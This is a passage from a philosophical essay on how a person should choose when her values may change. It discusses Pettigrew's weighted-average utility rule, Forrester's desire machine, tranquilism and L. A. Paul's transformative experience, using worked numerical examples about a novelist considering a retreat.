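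This is a middle position because it assesses desires without assuming that anything is good independently of them. It also seems to explain why you shouldn't enter the machine that makes you want whatever happens. Even if the desires you would have afterwards were coherent with one another, they wouldn't be a coherent development of the ones you have now.

The most basic of Forrester's three objections concerns the analogy with belief that makes the proposal appealing. People who make their beliefs more coherent also have to accommodate new observations, which keep their beliefs connected to the world. It isn't clear what plays this role for desires. The philosopher Dale Dorsey suggested that a person's judgement of a life, based on the experience of living it, could do so. But each of us lives only one life, which is too little to guide changes along the way, and someone who had lived in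 the desire machine would judge that life to be excellent.

He also objects that judging desires by their coherence gives the wrong results. Besides its trouble with growing up and with a person who wants nothing, this test can support terrible desires. For example, Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted well with his other desires.

His remaining objection is that coherence would explain only why you ought not to enter the machine. Somebody who had always been inside would still have more satisfied desires than the rest of us and so, on a desire theory of well-being, a better life. This objection matters a good deal to a theory of well-being but less to a theory of choice, since we have already seen that what is best for a person may differ from what it is rational for her to choose. Forrester replies that a desire theorist has little else to base advice on about a person's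 own good.

The coherence view doesn't help the novelist choose between desires that she can't satisfy together. Suppose she learned that she could not possibly have both the book and calm. She desires each, so she should desire both together, but she shouldn't desire what she knows to be impossible. She therefore has to give up one of the two desires, and the standards don't determine which. In the original example, where she has a small chance of both, her desires are already coherent and give her no reason to change them. She would need to find a conflict among them, such as one between her ambition and a wish to be rid of it, and also a reason to resolve it in one direction.

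### One true utility function

The appeal to objective value removes this gap by supposing that desires can be right or wrong. In the version that Pettigrew calls the "one true utility" solution, which resembles a view that the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood defends, exactly one utility function is correct. A person's own utilities are her best estimates of the correct ones:

U(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*V* | *a*) × V(*a*, *s*)

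Here *V* ranges over all the functions she thinks might be correct, and P(*V* | *a*) is the probability she gives to *V* being the correct one, supposing she performs *a*.

On this view, nobody's fundamental preferences change in the way that caused the problem. Pettigrew's Blandine spent years wanting to be a musician and now wants only to study particle physics. She has changed her mind about which life is more valuable, much as the man with the lottery tickets changed his mind about which ticket was the winner. New parents often describe their experience this way, saying that holding their baby taught them how important family is.

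Whose utilities should count then becomes a question about belief. Here philosophers have a familiar principle, called the Reflection Principle, which says that if you expect to be better informed tomorrow, your beliefs today should reflect what you expect to learn. For example, if you know that tomorrow you will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and you think these equally likely, you should be 65% confident now.

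Pettigrew applies it to Effie, who is twenty and wondering whether to join the army. She considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct. One gives a soldier's life 9 and the other 1, while both give a civilian's life 5. She therefore values the two lives equally, at 5. By thirty she will be 90% confident in one of the functions, but she can't predict which. She will then value a soldier's life at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. The average of these is 5, the value she gives it today. Her present and future standards agree in expectation, so she doesn't have to choose between them.

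However, later beliefs are not always better. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be sure he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. Pettigrew's Fernando can sign a binding commitment to donate a tenth of his pension. He now thinks it better to give the money to charity than to his children, but he knows that by retirement he will think the opposite. If he regards that shift as irrational, he can ignore it and sign.

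Fernando's partner, Franklin, is harder to advise. He ranks health charities above educational ones and expects to reverse this order by retirement, but he thinks both rankings and the change between them are reasonable. His later self will be no better or worse informed. Franklin should treat his later opinion as he would that of an equally sensible friend who disagrees with him.

How far he should move depends on how reliable he takes the two opinions to be. Pettigrew borrows an example from the philosophers Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec, in which ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them are right and one is wrong, but nobody can predict who it will be. If you judge a claim to be true, you should be 90% confident of it. If you then ask one of the others at random and he disagrees, your confidence should fall to 50%, since each of you is equally likely to be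 the one who is wrong. If he agrees, you can be certain. The same reasoning applies if the other nine are your own future selves.

An objectivist can therefore always decide by her present beliefs, once she has taken her other selves' opinions into account as evidence. Pettigrew explains that those selves can't complain of unfairness, because they all want their beliefs to be true and she has used their opinions to get as close to the truth as she can. The complaint is reasonable if utilities are not attempts to get anything right. Someone who decides for a group and learns what everybody values, but acts only on her own values, has not treated the others justly.

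Suppose the novelist begins to suspect that her later self will be right to rate every outcome 9. She gives this a probability of 1 − *p* and gives her current utility function a probability of *p*. If her later self is right, every outcome is worth 9 whether or not she goes on the retreat. Staying at work is therefore worth 6*p* + 9(1 − *p*), and the retreat is worth 3*p* + 9(1 − *p*). Staying is better by 3*p*, so she should stay unless she is certain that her later self is right, in which case it makes no difference what she does.

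She might instead learn at the retreat that calm matters far more than she thought. If the rival function gives 3 to the book, 8 to calm and 11 to both, the retreat scores 0.1 × 3 + 8 = 8.3 and staying scores 1.8. She should then go unless she is more than about 68% confident in her original function.

She also needs to know whether the retreat tends to lead people to true beliefs. Her later conviction is evidence only if she would have been less likely to acquire it had it been false. If months of silence make everybody stop caring about their work, whether or not the work is valuable, her change of heart is no more informative than the mushroom-eater's belief about outer space.

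Pettigrew rejects the solution because it requires too many facts about value. He accepts that some such facts exist. For example, almost everyone agrees that the destruction of the world would be worse than a scratch on his finger. But the solution also needs facts about whether particle physics is better than playing in a band, whether self-direction is better than conformity, and by exactly how much in each case. Without all these facts, people have no single correct function to estimate.

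This objection is persuasive, and weakening the view doesn't fully answer it. An objectivist could hold that the facts rule out some utility functions but leave many others equally acceptable. She could then explain what is wrong with caring more about a finger than about the world. But acceptable functions are likely to differ on choices like the one between a novel and a calm mind, so the weaker view leaves the original question unanswered in those cases.

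### Desires that fit their objects

*The Desire Machine* gives objective value a smaller role. It starts by observing that many states of mind can fit or fail to fit their objects. Fear is fitting if its object could harm you, admiration if its object is admirable, and a belief if it is true. Forrester argues that desire works the same way, because to desire something is to represent it as good. A desire is then more fitting the more desirable its object is.

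He builds this into a desire theory of well-being, on which your well-being is the sum of your satisfied desires, each weighted by how fitting it is. Unlike the previous kind of objectivist, he thinks a good thing benefits you only if you want it. Desirability can also vary between individuals. It is fitting for his dog, but not for him, to want dog food.

On this account, the desire machine harms its users. They have more satisfied desires than before, but Forrester thinks the weighted sum is lower, because injustice and a life without projects are not worth wanting.

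But the weighted sum needn't be lower. Forrester allows that perhaps no desire is completely unfitting. Suppose the machine gives someone ten thousand new desires for trivial facts, each with a thousandth of the weight of a fully fitting desire. Together they add as much to her well-being as ten fully fitting desires. To condemn the machine in every case, he would have to give such desires no weight at all, or hold that satisfying some desires, such as a desire for injustice, makes a life worse. Either change seems natural, but each requires a theory of what is desirable that does more than rank things as better or worse.

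The novelist who rates every outcome alike has, as far as her preferences go, no desires left to satisfy, so the account favours staying at work. Suppose instead that she would lose interest in the book but still want calm as much as she does now, and that we weight desires by strength as well as fit. If both desires are fully fitting, staying at work wins by 6 to 2. If her desire for the book is only a fifth as fitting as her desire for calm, perhaps because she mostly wants to outdo a rival, staying scores 1.2 and the retreat wins. She would need to know how much the book is worth wanting, a hard question, but one novelists already ask themselves.

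### Views on which only experience matters

A person can also assess her options only by how the resulting lives would feel, regardless of what anyone wants. A hedonist thinks that we desire pleasure because it is good, and not the other way round. The novelist's ratings are no guide here, since she might rate a finished book at 10 and still be miserable on publication day. A hedonist would compare how the two lives would feel hour by hour, including the novelist's long mornings at her desk.

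Gloor (2017), in *Tranquilism*, proposes a different account of which experiences are best. Drawing on Buddhism and Epicurus, he holds that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change. A craving is a conscious need for one's present experience to be different, and the stronger it is, the worse the moment is for her. It may begin with the thought of something pleasant, as when a smoker imagines a cigarette, or with something that bothers her now, such as an uncomfortable shoe.

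Hedonists place experiences on a scale that runs from bad through neutral to good. Gloor's scale runs from perfect moments to increasingly imperfect ones, with no positive half. Perfect moments include intense pleasure, deep absorption in a task and the tranquillity of meditation, and all are equally good. In his view, pleasure is useful because it drives out cravings, but a contented person loses nothing by not having more of it.

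Gloor's view also differs from every theory based on satisfying desires. Suppose you are at work, longing to be at the beach, and then a colleague starts an enjoyable conversation and you forget about the beach. Your wish has not come true, but nothing is wrong any more. Gloor infers that a craving is bad in itself, and that getting what you craved matters only as one way to end it. He also cites as support pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report that they feel pain but are not bothered by it.

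Gloor asks us to imagine lying half-asleep in a warm bed at three in the morning. We could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of our lives if we first walked through the cold for a minute, though we would remember none of it the next day. Someone might get up because her goal is to enjoy as much pleasure as possible, or because thinking about it makes her crave it. But Gloor thinks it would also be perfectly fine to stay in bed. A hedonist can agree that the sleeper feels no lack and still say that she is missing something wonderful. The example shows that we can be content without pleasure, but it doesn't show that more pleasure wouldn't be better for us.

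The view has a more troubling consequence, which Gloor accepts. If the best experiences are those without craving, then it is plausible that unconsciousness, which also contains no craving, is just as good. If tranquilism were a complete guide to life, dreamless sleep would then count as highly as the novelist's happiest day. But Gloor offers it only as an account of the value of experiences, and he allows that achieving one's goals may matter as well. He is also a moral anti-realist, in the sense that he doesn't think there are goals that everyone has reason to adopt, so it may be that neither people who aim at pleasure nor people who don't are making a mistake.

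A tranquilist would not necessarily send the novelist on the retreat. Gloor distinguishes cravings from preferences, which we have even when asleep, and from desires that come from reflecting on our goals. The novelist could want, on reflection, to finish the book without craving it. If she is usually absorbed when she writes, her working days may already be nearly perfect by his standard. The case for the retreat depends on how often her ambition makes her restless, and on whether she could lose the restlessness and keep the ambition. Some meditators describe living with little or no craving, and whether they keep their goals is an empirical question.

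*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that raises a problem for both of these views. A happy and fulfilled person who took it would abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but would feel better over her lifetime as a whole. If feeling better is all that is good for her, she should take it. According to the post, taking it could be worse for her if she would rather honour her present attachments. A hedonist has to reply that she is wrong about her own good. Gloor can count her goals alongside her experiences, but he would then have to choose between the goals she has now and those she would have after the pill.

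## Weighing the utilities of past, present and future selves

The answers so far each let one standard settle the novelist's choice. Under Pettigrew's "aggregate utility solution", a person's decision utilities should instead be a weighted average of the local utilities of her past, present and future selves. He compares a person to a company whose members are her selves at different times. The present self is the chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all.

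### The rule at work

In the formula for expected utility, each state *s* must now specify how the agent's values develop as well as what happens around her. Let U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ be her utility functions at successive times in that state. Her decision utility is

D(*a*, *s*) = α₁U₁(*a*, *s*) + α₂U₂(*a*, *s*) + … + αₙUₙ(*a*, *s*)

The weights α₁ to αₙ lie between 0 and 1, add up to 1, and may differ between states. She should choose an act that maximises Σ P(*s* | *a*) × D(*a*, *s*).

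The probabilities in this sum are her present ones, which can already reflect her other selves' opinions. Utilities are different, because learning that another self wants something doesn't show that it is worth wanting.

Suppose the novelist gives weight *w* to her later self and 1 − *w* to her present one. If she stays at work, her utility function won't change, so both selves rate staying at 6 and the weighted score is also 6. Her present self rates the retreat at 3 and her later self would rate it at 9, so its weighted score is 3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*. She should go only if *w* is more than one half. Setting *w* to 0 gives the present-goal rule, and setting it to 1 gives the later-satisfaction rule.

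The average avoids one of Pettigrew's complaints about the later-satisfaction rule, that it makes Aneri join the police for a tiny gain. In his figures, she now rates police work at 3 and conservation at 5, and as a police officer she would rate her job at 10. Police work scores 3 + 7*w*, so she should join if *w* is more than 2/7. But if she would later rate it at only 5.1, *w* would have to be above 0.95.

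The present self's preferences can also break ties between options that would satisfy future selves equally. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. If she would be equally glad either way, the later-satisfaction rule gives her no reason to wait. Under the weighted average, she should wait because her present self strongly prefers to.

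### Why average?

Pettigrew combines the selves' utilities. He considers combining their preferences or expected utilities instead, but two selves can agree about what to do for conflicting reasons, and he thinks such superficial agreement isn't worth preserving. He argues for averaging the utilities because a compromise shouldn't be further than necessary from what the members of the group think.

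In his example, three friends have these utilities for an evening at the cinema and an evening of darts:

| | Cinema | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 3 | 6 |
| Pepijn | 8 | 9 |
| Quentin | 6 | 3 |
| A bad compromise | 6 | 1 |
| A better one | 6 | 4 |

The better compromise is closer to every friend. If we plot the three friends as points on a graph, their weighted averages fill the triangle between them. We can move closer to all three friends at once from any point outside the triangle, but any move from a point inside it takes us further from at least one friend. A theorem extends this to any number of people and options.

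The theorem assumes that we measure the distance between two people's utilities as we would between two points on a map. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions. One is that adding an option on which two people agree does not increase the distance between them. Another is that the distance does increase if one of them swaps her ratings of two options and so no longer ranks them in the same order as the other person. Someone who rejected one of the conditions could use a different measure and might reach a different compromise. Pettigrew also admits that no way of combining judgements has every feature that theorists have found attractive.

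The argument has a larger gap when applied to the novelist. It concerns how one group should rate its options, but each of her options produces a different group. If she goes on the retreat, the group consists of an ambitious self and a calm one, and with *w* = 0.6 their average for the retreat is 6.6. If she stays, the group consists of two ambitious selves, whose average for staying is 6. Under the rule, she should therefore go. But the ambitious and calm selves give staying an average of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 9 = 7.8, and the two ambitious selves also prefer staying, so neither group would choose the retreat by its own average.

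This happens because the rule counts only how each self rates the life she actually leads, as Bykvist's diagonal comparison does. Pettigrew defends this feature with another example. Pill A makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. Pill B makes you hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it comes with chocolate ice cream. You will prefer chocolate whichever pill you take, yet you should obviously take pill A and enjoy the sorbet.

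The dessert example is convincing about desserts, but it doesn't show that the novelist should treat her ambition the same way, because anyone who wants a pleasant taste would take pill A for the sake of her present goals alone.

### When a finer description changes the answer

The averaged preferences can also be unstable, because they may depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to adopt a child who is equally likely to be quiet or lively. She rates life with a quiet child at 10, life with a lively child at 0 and not adopting at 6. As a parent she would keep these ratings but be 90% confident, for no good reason, that the child was quiet. She gives equal weight to her present self and her future parent self.

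If the only outcomes are "adopt" and "don't adopt", her present self rates adopting at 5 and her later self rates it at 0.9 × 10 = 9. The average is 7, so she should adopt. If we split adoption into its two possible results, both selves rate one at 10 and the other at 0, and the rule uses only her present probabilities. Adopting then scores 5, so she shouldn't adopt. The answers differ because, under the coarse description, her later self's rating of adopting includes that self's beliefs about how likely each result is.

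Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in so much detail that nothing further would matter to any past, present or possible future self. Here that means using the second description, which gives 5. The remedy seems right, since the rule was meant to leave out the beliefs of later selves. It is also demanding, because the woman has to list everything she might ever come to care about.

In his own, more elaborate example, he imagines adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert, and coming to value whichever temperament he thinks she has. In the 2018 draft of his book, adopting her scores 2 on the coarse description and 0 on the fine one, while not adopting scores 1. However, his figures give a one-in-six chance to Sophie being an introvert after the evidence has made him certain that she is an extrovert, and the same chance to the reverse. If the probabilities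 match what he will later believe, adopting scores 2 on both descriptions. The case of the overconfident parent shows that the instability is real, but it is less widespread than he suggests.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The novelist's answer depends on the assumption that her later 9 is on the same scale as her present 3 and 6. Any other constant would describe her indifference after the retreat equally well:

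| Her later rating of everything | Score for the retreat | When she should go |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3 + 1.5*w* | Never |
| 9 | 3 + 6*w* | If *w* is above 1/2 |
| 18 | 3 + 15*w* | If *w* is above 1/5 |

The first row halves her later scale. Even if she gives her later self all the weight, the retreat then scores only 4.5.

When a fixed group of people makes a choice, their utility scales only need to share a unit. Adding 10 to all of one member's utilities raises every option's score by the same amount, so the decision stays the same. But the calm novelist exists only if the present novelist goes on the retreat. Adding 10 to the calm novelist's ratings adds 10*w* to the retreat's score and nothing to the score for staying. The selves' scales must therefore share a zero as well as a unit.

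Pettigrew believes that comparing one self's desires with another's makes sense because he takes the strength of a desire to be a real quantity. It affects how disappointed people are when they don't get what they want, how much they hope for it and what risks they will take for it. He still needs a way to make the comparison.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested that we can imagine being different people in different situations and rank those possibilities. A prospective parent could then compare losing her job now with seeing her grown-up child lose a job later. L. A. Paul denies that people can imagine a parent's outlook before becoming parents, and Pettigrew also doubts it.

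A simpler proposal is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that it makes utilities depend on things that shouldn't affect them. In his example, Michael keeps thinking of worse tortures that his family could suffer. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and takes the value 0, which raises his utility for other things, such as lemon ice cream, even though he doesn't value ice cream any more than before.

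The zero-one rule gives no answer for the calm novelist. To convert a self's rating to the zero-one scale, we subtract that self's lowest rating and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest ratings. Her present ratings run from 0 to 12, so staying becomes 6/12 = 0.5 and the retreat becomes 3/12 = 0.25. Her later ratings are all 9, so converting them would require dividing 0 by 0.

We could assign her a number, but our choice of number would then determine the answer. If we picked 1, she should go whenever *w* was above one third, and if we picked 0.5 or less, going on the retreat would never score higher than staying.

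The zero-one rule does no better with a self who is almost indifferent. Suppose she came home with no preferences except a faint one for jasmine tea over green. A life with jasmine tea would then score 1, the same score that a life with both a finished book and a calm mind gets from her now.

Pettigrew also considers looking for fixed points, an idea he takes from Jacob Ross's work on choosing between moral theories. If two selves agree on how much they value each of two outcomes, and neither self is indifferent between the outcomes, then those outcomes fix the unit and the zero for comparing the selves' utilities. But he concludes that a change in values usually alters the rating of every complete outcome, leaving no fixed points. For example, police work won't change Aneri's taste for chocolate or vanilla ice cream. But if she becomes a police officer, eating chocolate ice cream will mean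 eating it as a police officer, and she will value that whole situation more than she does now.

The interval between the two flavours may stay the same for Aneri. This interval is how much better her life is with chocolate than with vanilla, all else being equal. A fixed interval provides a common unit but no common zero, so it isn't enough.

Pettigrew settles on matching intervals. A person judges that an outcome's value will rise or fall between her present and later selves by as much as two outcomes now differ in value for her. For example, Aneri might judge that the value of life as a police officer with chocolate ice cream will change by as much as the present gap in value between that life and the same life with vanilla. Two suitable judgements of this kind fix both the unit and the zero.

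The novelist needs only one such judgement, because a function that rates everything the same contains only one number. She now rates a finished book at 10 and calm without a book at 2, a gap of 8. If she judges that her rating of calm without a book will rise by seven eighths of that gap, or 7, her later rating is 9. If she judges that it will rise by half as much, or 3.5, her later rating is 5.5, and she should never go.

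The method makes her question precise, but it may not help her answer it. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to ask people to compare differences in value, since they don't have to sense the absolute strength of any desire. But the signs he uses to judge a desire's strength mostly show how much more a person wants one thing than another. No outcome would disappoint the calm novelist, and she wouldn't hope for one over another or take a risk to get it. We couldn't use these signs to tell her 9 from a 0, so the 9 would again have to measure a feeling such as gladness.

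### How much weight each self should get

Pettigrew finds that rationality rules out few weights. He suggests what a person might reasonably consider when setting them, drawing on Derek Parfit's view that we have reason to care more about the selves we are more closely connected to.

Most people would rather have a pleasure sooner rather than later, and fear of dying first doesn't fully explain this. Suppose you prefer one block of chocolate today to two in a week, even though the second block would add as much to your life as the first. If your only reason were that you might not survive, you would have to think you had at least an even chance of dying within the week. Parfit's explanation is that you will share more memories, beliefs and hopes with your self of next week than with your self in thirty years, so you may reasonably care more about next week's self.

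Psychological connection fades unevenly. You forget scratching your nose within minutes, but you may remember for years the day a friend told you she was pregnant. The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that anyone who discounts the future in this way will sometimes reverse their preferences as time passes and can lose money as a result. Pettigrew accepts this but denies that it makes the person irrational. He could prevent the reversals by giving every self the same weight at all times, but he thinks people would then feel alienated from their own decisions.

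Shared values are another kind of connection between selves. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and he has his wife promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. Years later he has lost his ideals and does ask. Parfit thinks she should refuse, because the older man is different enough from the younger one that he can't release her from her promise. Pettigrew concludes that you should give a self more weight the closer its values are to your present ones, counting only values that bear on the decision.

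The novelist would come home from the retreat with her memories, friends and most of her beliefs, so by Parfit's first measure her later self deserves a good deal of weight. But her later values would be very different from her present ones on the one question that matters to the decision, whether the book is worth finishing. She needs to know whether *w* is above one half, but the theory doesn't specify how to weigh these two kinds of connection against each other.

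Susanne Burri's main complaint in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022) is that Pettigrew's theory gives too little guidance. Fernando can bind himself to give a tenth of his pension to charity, and he should do so if he gives most weight to his present, charitable self. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now rather spend that money on quirky portraits but knows that she will want to give it to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buy the portraits. Burri thinks it at least as reasonable to give more weight to the self with the better values. The theory allows this too, since it lets us add further grounds for weighting, but because it allows either answer, it gives Fernanda little guidance. Burri still recommends the book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

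In a 2021 review of the book, Strohmaier suggests that higher-order utilities deserve more than the three pages they get. They could provide one of the missing reasons for weighting some selves more than others. Giang wishes he were less serious, so he might give extra weight to the self who has learned to joke. The novelist could give her calm self more weight if she wishes she were free of her ambition, and less if she is proud of it.

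### What past selves are owed

Pettigrew argues for giving past selves some weight, whereas the philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to decide partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew begins with a case involving two people. Roshni's grandmother, who has since died, gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but few people would blame her if her grandmother's wish led her to go.

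Blandine's past selves are in a similar position. They wanted to be musicians, and they stayed in to practise and study while their friends went out. Because they studied, she now has an offer to read physics, which she has come to love. Pettigrew argues that a self who has justly benefited from past selves' sacrifices ought to give those selves' preferences some weight. The obligation is stronger when the sacrifice was larger and when the current self chose to accept the benefit.

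He adds a condition to prevent moral blackmail. Someone who does you a favour in order to put you in his debt has made an investment, and you owe him nothing for it. Likewise, Roshni's grandmother made a sacrifice in his sense if she taught Roshni so that she would be free to choose, but not if she taught her so that she would go to university.

An awkward consequence of the condition is that the past selves who cared most about a project may have the weakest claim to see it finished. If a past self gave up her evenings so that a novel would one day exist, she did it for the novel, and her successor owes her nothing for that sacrifice. Her successor would owe her something if she had worked hard just to keep her options open.

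Suppose the calm novelist gives her past selves even a small weight when she gets home and decides whether to go back to her book. Her present and later selves rate every outcome 9, so they add the same amount to both options. Her past selves want the book, so writing scores higher as long as it won't disturb her calm. By this rule, she should keep working towards a goal she no longer has.

### Rigging the vote

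If an agent gives weight to the utilities of its future selves, it can influence the result by choosing what those selves will be like. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection and directs it at anyone who gives all selves equal weight. For example, a woman in an oppressive society could become an activist or learn to approve of the oppression. With invented numbers, activism would improve the society somewhat, and her past, present and future selves would all rate it at 6. If she learned to approve, her past and present selves would rate the society at 2, but her future self would rate it at 15. The averages are 6 and 6.33, so under equal weighting she should learn to approve.

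Pettigrew finds such conclusions monstrous. One way to avoid them is to give no weight to selves whose values are morally impermissible. But this restriction doesn't apply to someone who drops a harmless ambition for goals that are easier to satisfy, and she may also have sold out. His other safeguard is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from those of the present self.

This works only if the weight falls quickly enough. Suppose the novelist could choose a retreat that made her rate everything at *k* instead of 9. The retreat would score 3 + (*k* − 3)*w*, which is more than 6 whenever *w* is above 3/(*k* − 3). The later self therefore needs a weight above one half if *k* is 9, one tenth if *k* is 33, and one hundredth if *k* is 303. A sufficiently enthusiastic later self can outweigh the present one under any fixed weight above zero. To prevent this, the weight has to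 fall at least as fast as 3/(*k* − 3) as *k* grows. Pettigrew says that in Fernando's case the later self's growing extremity and shrinking weight balance out, but he doesn't specify a rate that would ensure this.

The agent can't give one of its selves more weight just by writing down a bigger utility, because the number means nothing until we convert it to the agent's present scale. To add that weight, the agent must actually come to value its life that much more. People can do this only to a limited extent.

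Future selves can more easily outnumber the present self. Suppose the novelist expects to live another forty years, counts one later self for each year, and gives her present self five times the weight of any later one. Her later selves still have 40/45 of the total weight, or about 0.89, so she should go on the retreat.

She could also change gradually. A single long retreat would produce a self with values far from her present ones, so she gives that self little weight. A short retreat would barely change her values, so she gives the resulting self more weight. When she then considers another short retreat, she measures distance from her new values. She might eventually reach an indifference that she would have rejected at the start. Giving weight to her past selves would slow her down, because the further she went, the more past selves she would have who wanted the book.

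Other people can also change the values a person will later hold. Governments and companies sometimes nudge people by arranging their options to steer their choices, and one test of a nudge is whether those people approve of it afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein worry that a nudge may pass this test only because it changed the values of the person judging it. Pettigrew has used his aggregate account to look for a better test. On that account, the later self's values are weighed together with those of the person's other selves, so later approval alone doesn't justify a nudge.

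### Choosing a worldview

Economists have used a similar average to explain how people acquire their values. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A person's "mindset flexibility" determines how much weight she gives to the worldview she expects to have, relative to her current one.

The online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues (2020) contains a version with two possible actions. A worldview is a number between 0 and 1. Someone with worldview α chooses a new one, α′, to maximise

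(1 − λ) × U(α′, *z*(α′)) + λ × U(α, *z*(α′))

Here *z*(α′) is the best action under the new worldview, and λ is the weight on the present worldview. This is the novelist's formula with 1 − λ in place of *w*. Bernheim and colleagues prove that the solution is always an extreme worldview, either 0 or 1.

An invented example shows why extreme worldviews do well. Yasmin can become a painter or a banker. Under worldview α, painting is worth 10α and banking is worth 8(1 − α). Her present worldview is α = 0.4, so she rates painting at 4 and banking at 4.8. She gives equal weight to her present and future worldviews.

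| Her plan | Rating by new worldview | Rating by present worldview | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her worldview and become a banker | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Adopt worldview 0 and become a banker | 8 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Adopt worldview 1 and become a painter | 10 | 4 | 7 |

If a person choosing between painting and banking adopted a moderate worldview, she would be less than fully enthusiastic about either career, so she gains by adopting one that fully favours painting. She becomes a devoted painter, although she would do better as a banker by the standards of her present worldview.

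Bernheim and colleagues want to explain behaviour, whereas Pettigrew wants to advise people how to choose. The weight λ in the formula also stays the same however far the new worldview is from the old one, so nothing discourages a complete conversion. If Yasmin followed Pettigrew and gave less weight to selves with distant values, she might give a future self who is a wholehearted painter a weight of 0.1. Painting would then score 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, less than the 4.8 she gets by staying as she is.

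She would still have a reason to become a wholehearted banker. With the same weight of 0.1, that plan scores 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4.8 = 5.12. Her present self loses nothing, because she was going to be a banker anyway, and her later self will enjoy the job more. Any positive weight on the later self is enough to give her this reason.

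## Deciding without a settled utility function

To use any of these rules, the novelist has to rate a life she hasn't lived. She rates calm at 2 and expects to rate everything at 9 after the retreat. But if she has never been calm for longer than an afternoon, she may have no good grounds for either rating. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can do the usual calculation for such choices, and others conclude that it is the wrong calculation.

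### What you cannot know beforehand

L. A. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, as when someone who has lived in a black-and-white room sees red for the first time. It is personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, illustrates experiences that do both with an offer from Dracula to make you a vampire, tonight or never. A friend who accepted tells you that he loves it, and that you would have to become a vampire to understand why. Paul thinks that having a child, emigrating and joining the army can also be transformative in both ways.

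To calculate the expected utility of having a child, you need a utility for being a parent. That utility depends partly on what being a parent would be like for you, which you can't find out until you are one, so you can't complete the calculation beforehand. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can’t Expect When You’re Expecting* that it therefore isn't rational to base your choice on projections of what having a child would be like, whether you decide to have one or to remain childless.

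The change in preferences also means that other people's reports may not help, even if they are accurate. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, points out that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but that this is no reason to have one. The dispute over whether later satisfaction counts is familiar, whereas the missing utility value is a new problem that would arise even for someone whose preferences never changed.

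Pettigrew argues that the missing number is a problem for only some versions of decision theory. Suppose a man takes an umbrella because he copies Mary Poppins, and taking it happens to maximise his expected utility. If rationality depends only on what he chose, he was rational, and so is a parent who guesses right. The problem arises only if a rational person must choose an act because it maximises expected utility, and if utilities are more basic than preferences, since otherwise you could work them out from your preferences. But the novelist wants advice, so it doesn't help her much to hear that a lucky guess would count as rational.

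### Choosing in order to find out

Paul wants to keep expected utility theory but change the question we use it to answer. Her example is the durian, a fruit that many people love and many hate. If you have never tasted one, you can't sensibly ask whether you would enjoy it, but you can ask whether you want to discover what it tastes like. Similarly, in a life-changing choice, you ask whether you want to discover who you would become. Someone may rationally refuse to have children because she prefers to remain who she is, even if she would have been happier as a parent.

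Pettigrew objects that eating a durian and discovering its taste are the same event, so the new description changes nothing by itself. The proposal makes a difference only because it counts the value of the discovery and ignores everything else. Yet you may know a good deal about how an option would affect your long-term projects or other people. If one factor is unknown, it makes more sense to leave out only that factor.

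This is a fair criticism of the original proposal. In her later reply, Paul insists that moral and other objective values also count, and that we turn to discovery because those values often don't settle the matter. Discovery is then one consideration among several, and we can write the proposal as maximisation. Let *r* be the value the novelist places on finding out who she would become. If we leave out the unknown value of calm, the retreat scores 0.1 × 10 + *r* and staying scores 6, so she should go if *r* is above 5.

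This lets her decide, and it is an ordinary use of the present-goal rule because *r* measures something she wants now. But she has to judge whether an unknown discovery is worth more than half a finished book, which is almost as hard as putting a value on calm.

The wish to discover also supports too many options, since even a lobotomy would be a discovery. Anyone who wants to discover parenthood in particular must have a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and the knowledge that gives her this reason is also evidence about how much she would value being a parent.

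### Treating future utilities as unknown facts

Pettigrew and several other philosophers treat the missing number like any other unknown. Their fine-graining reply divides the state "I become a parent" into finer states, one for each value that parenthood might have for the person choosing, and gives each a probability.

In Pettigrew's example, 30% of parents give parenthood a utility of −12, 60% give it 3 and 10% give it 10. If he uses these figures as his own probabilities and is sure his application to adopt would succeed, the expected utility of applying is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. If remaining childless has a utility of 0, he shouldn't apply, even though 70% of parents give parenthood a positive utility.

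The novelist can do this too. The retreat scores 0.1 × 10 plus the expected value of calm, so she should go if that expected value is above 5. If she thinks calm is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10, its expected value is 6 and the retreat scores higher, 7 to 6. Fine-graining therefore lets her decide by the ordinary rule of maximising. It doesn't settle whose standards the possible values should express. Pettigrew's weighting rule also relies on states that specify a person's future utilities, so he needs the reply to work.

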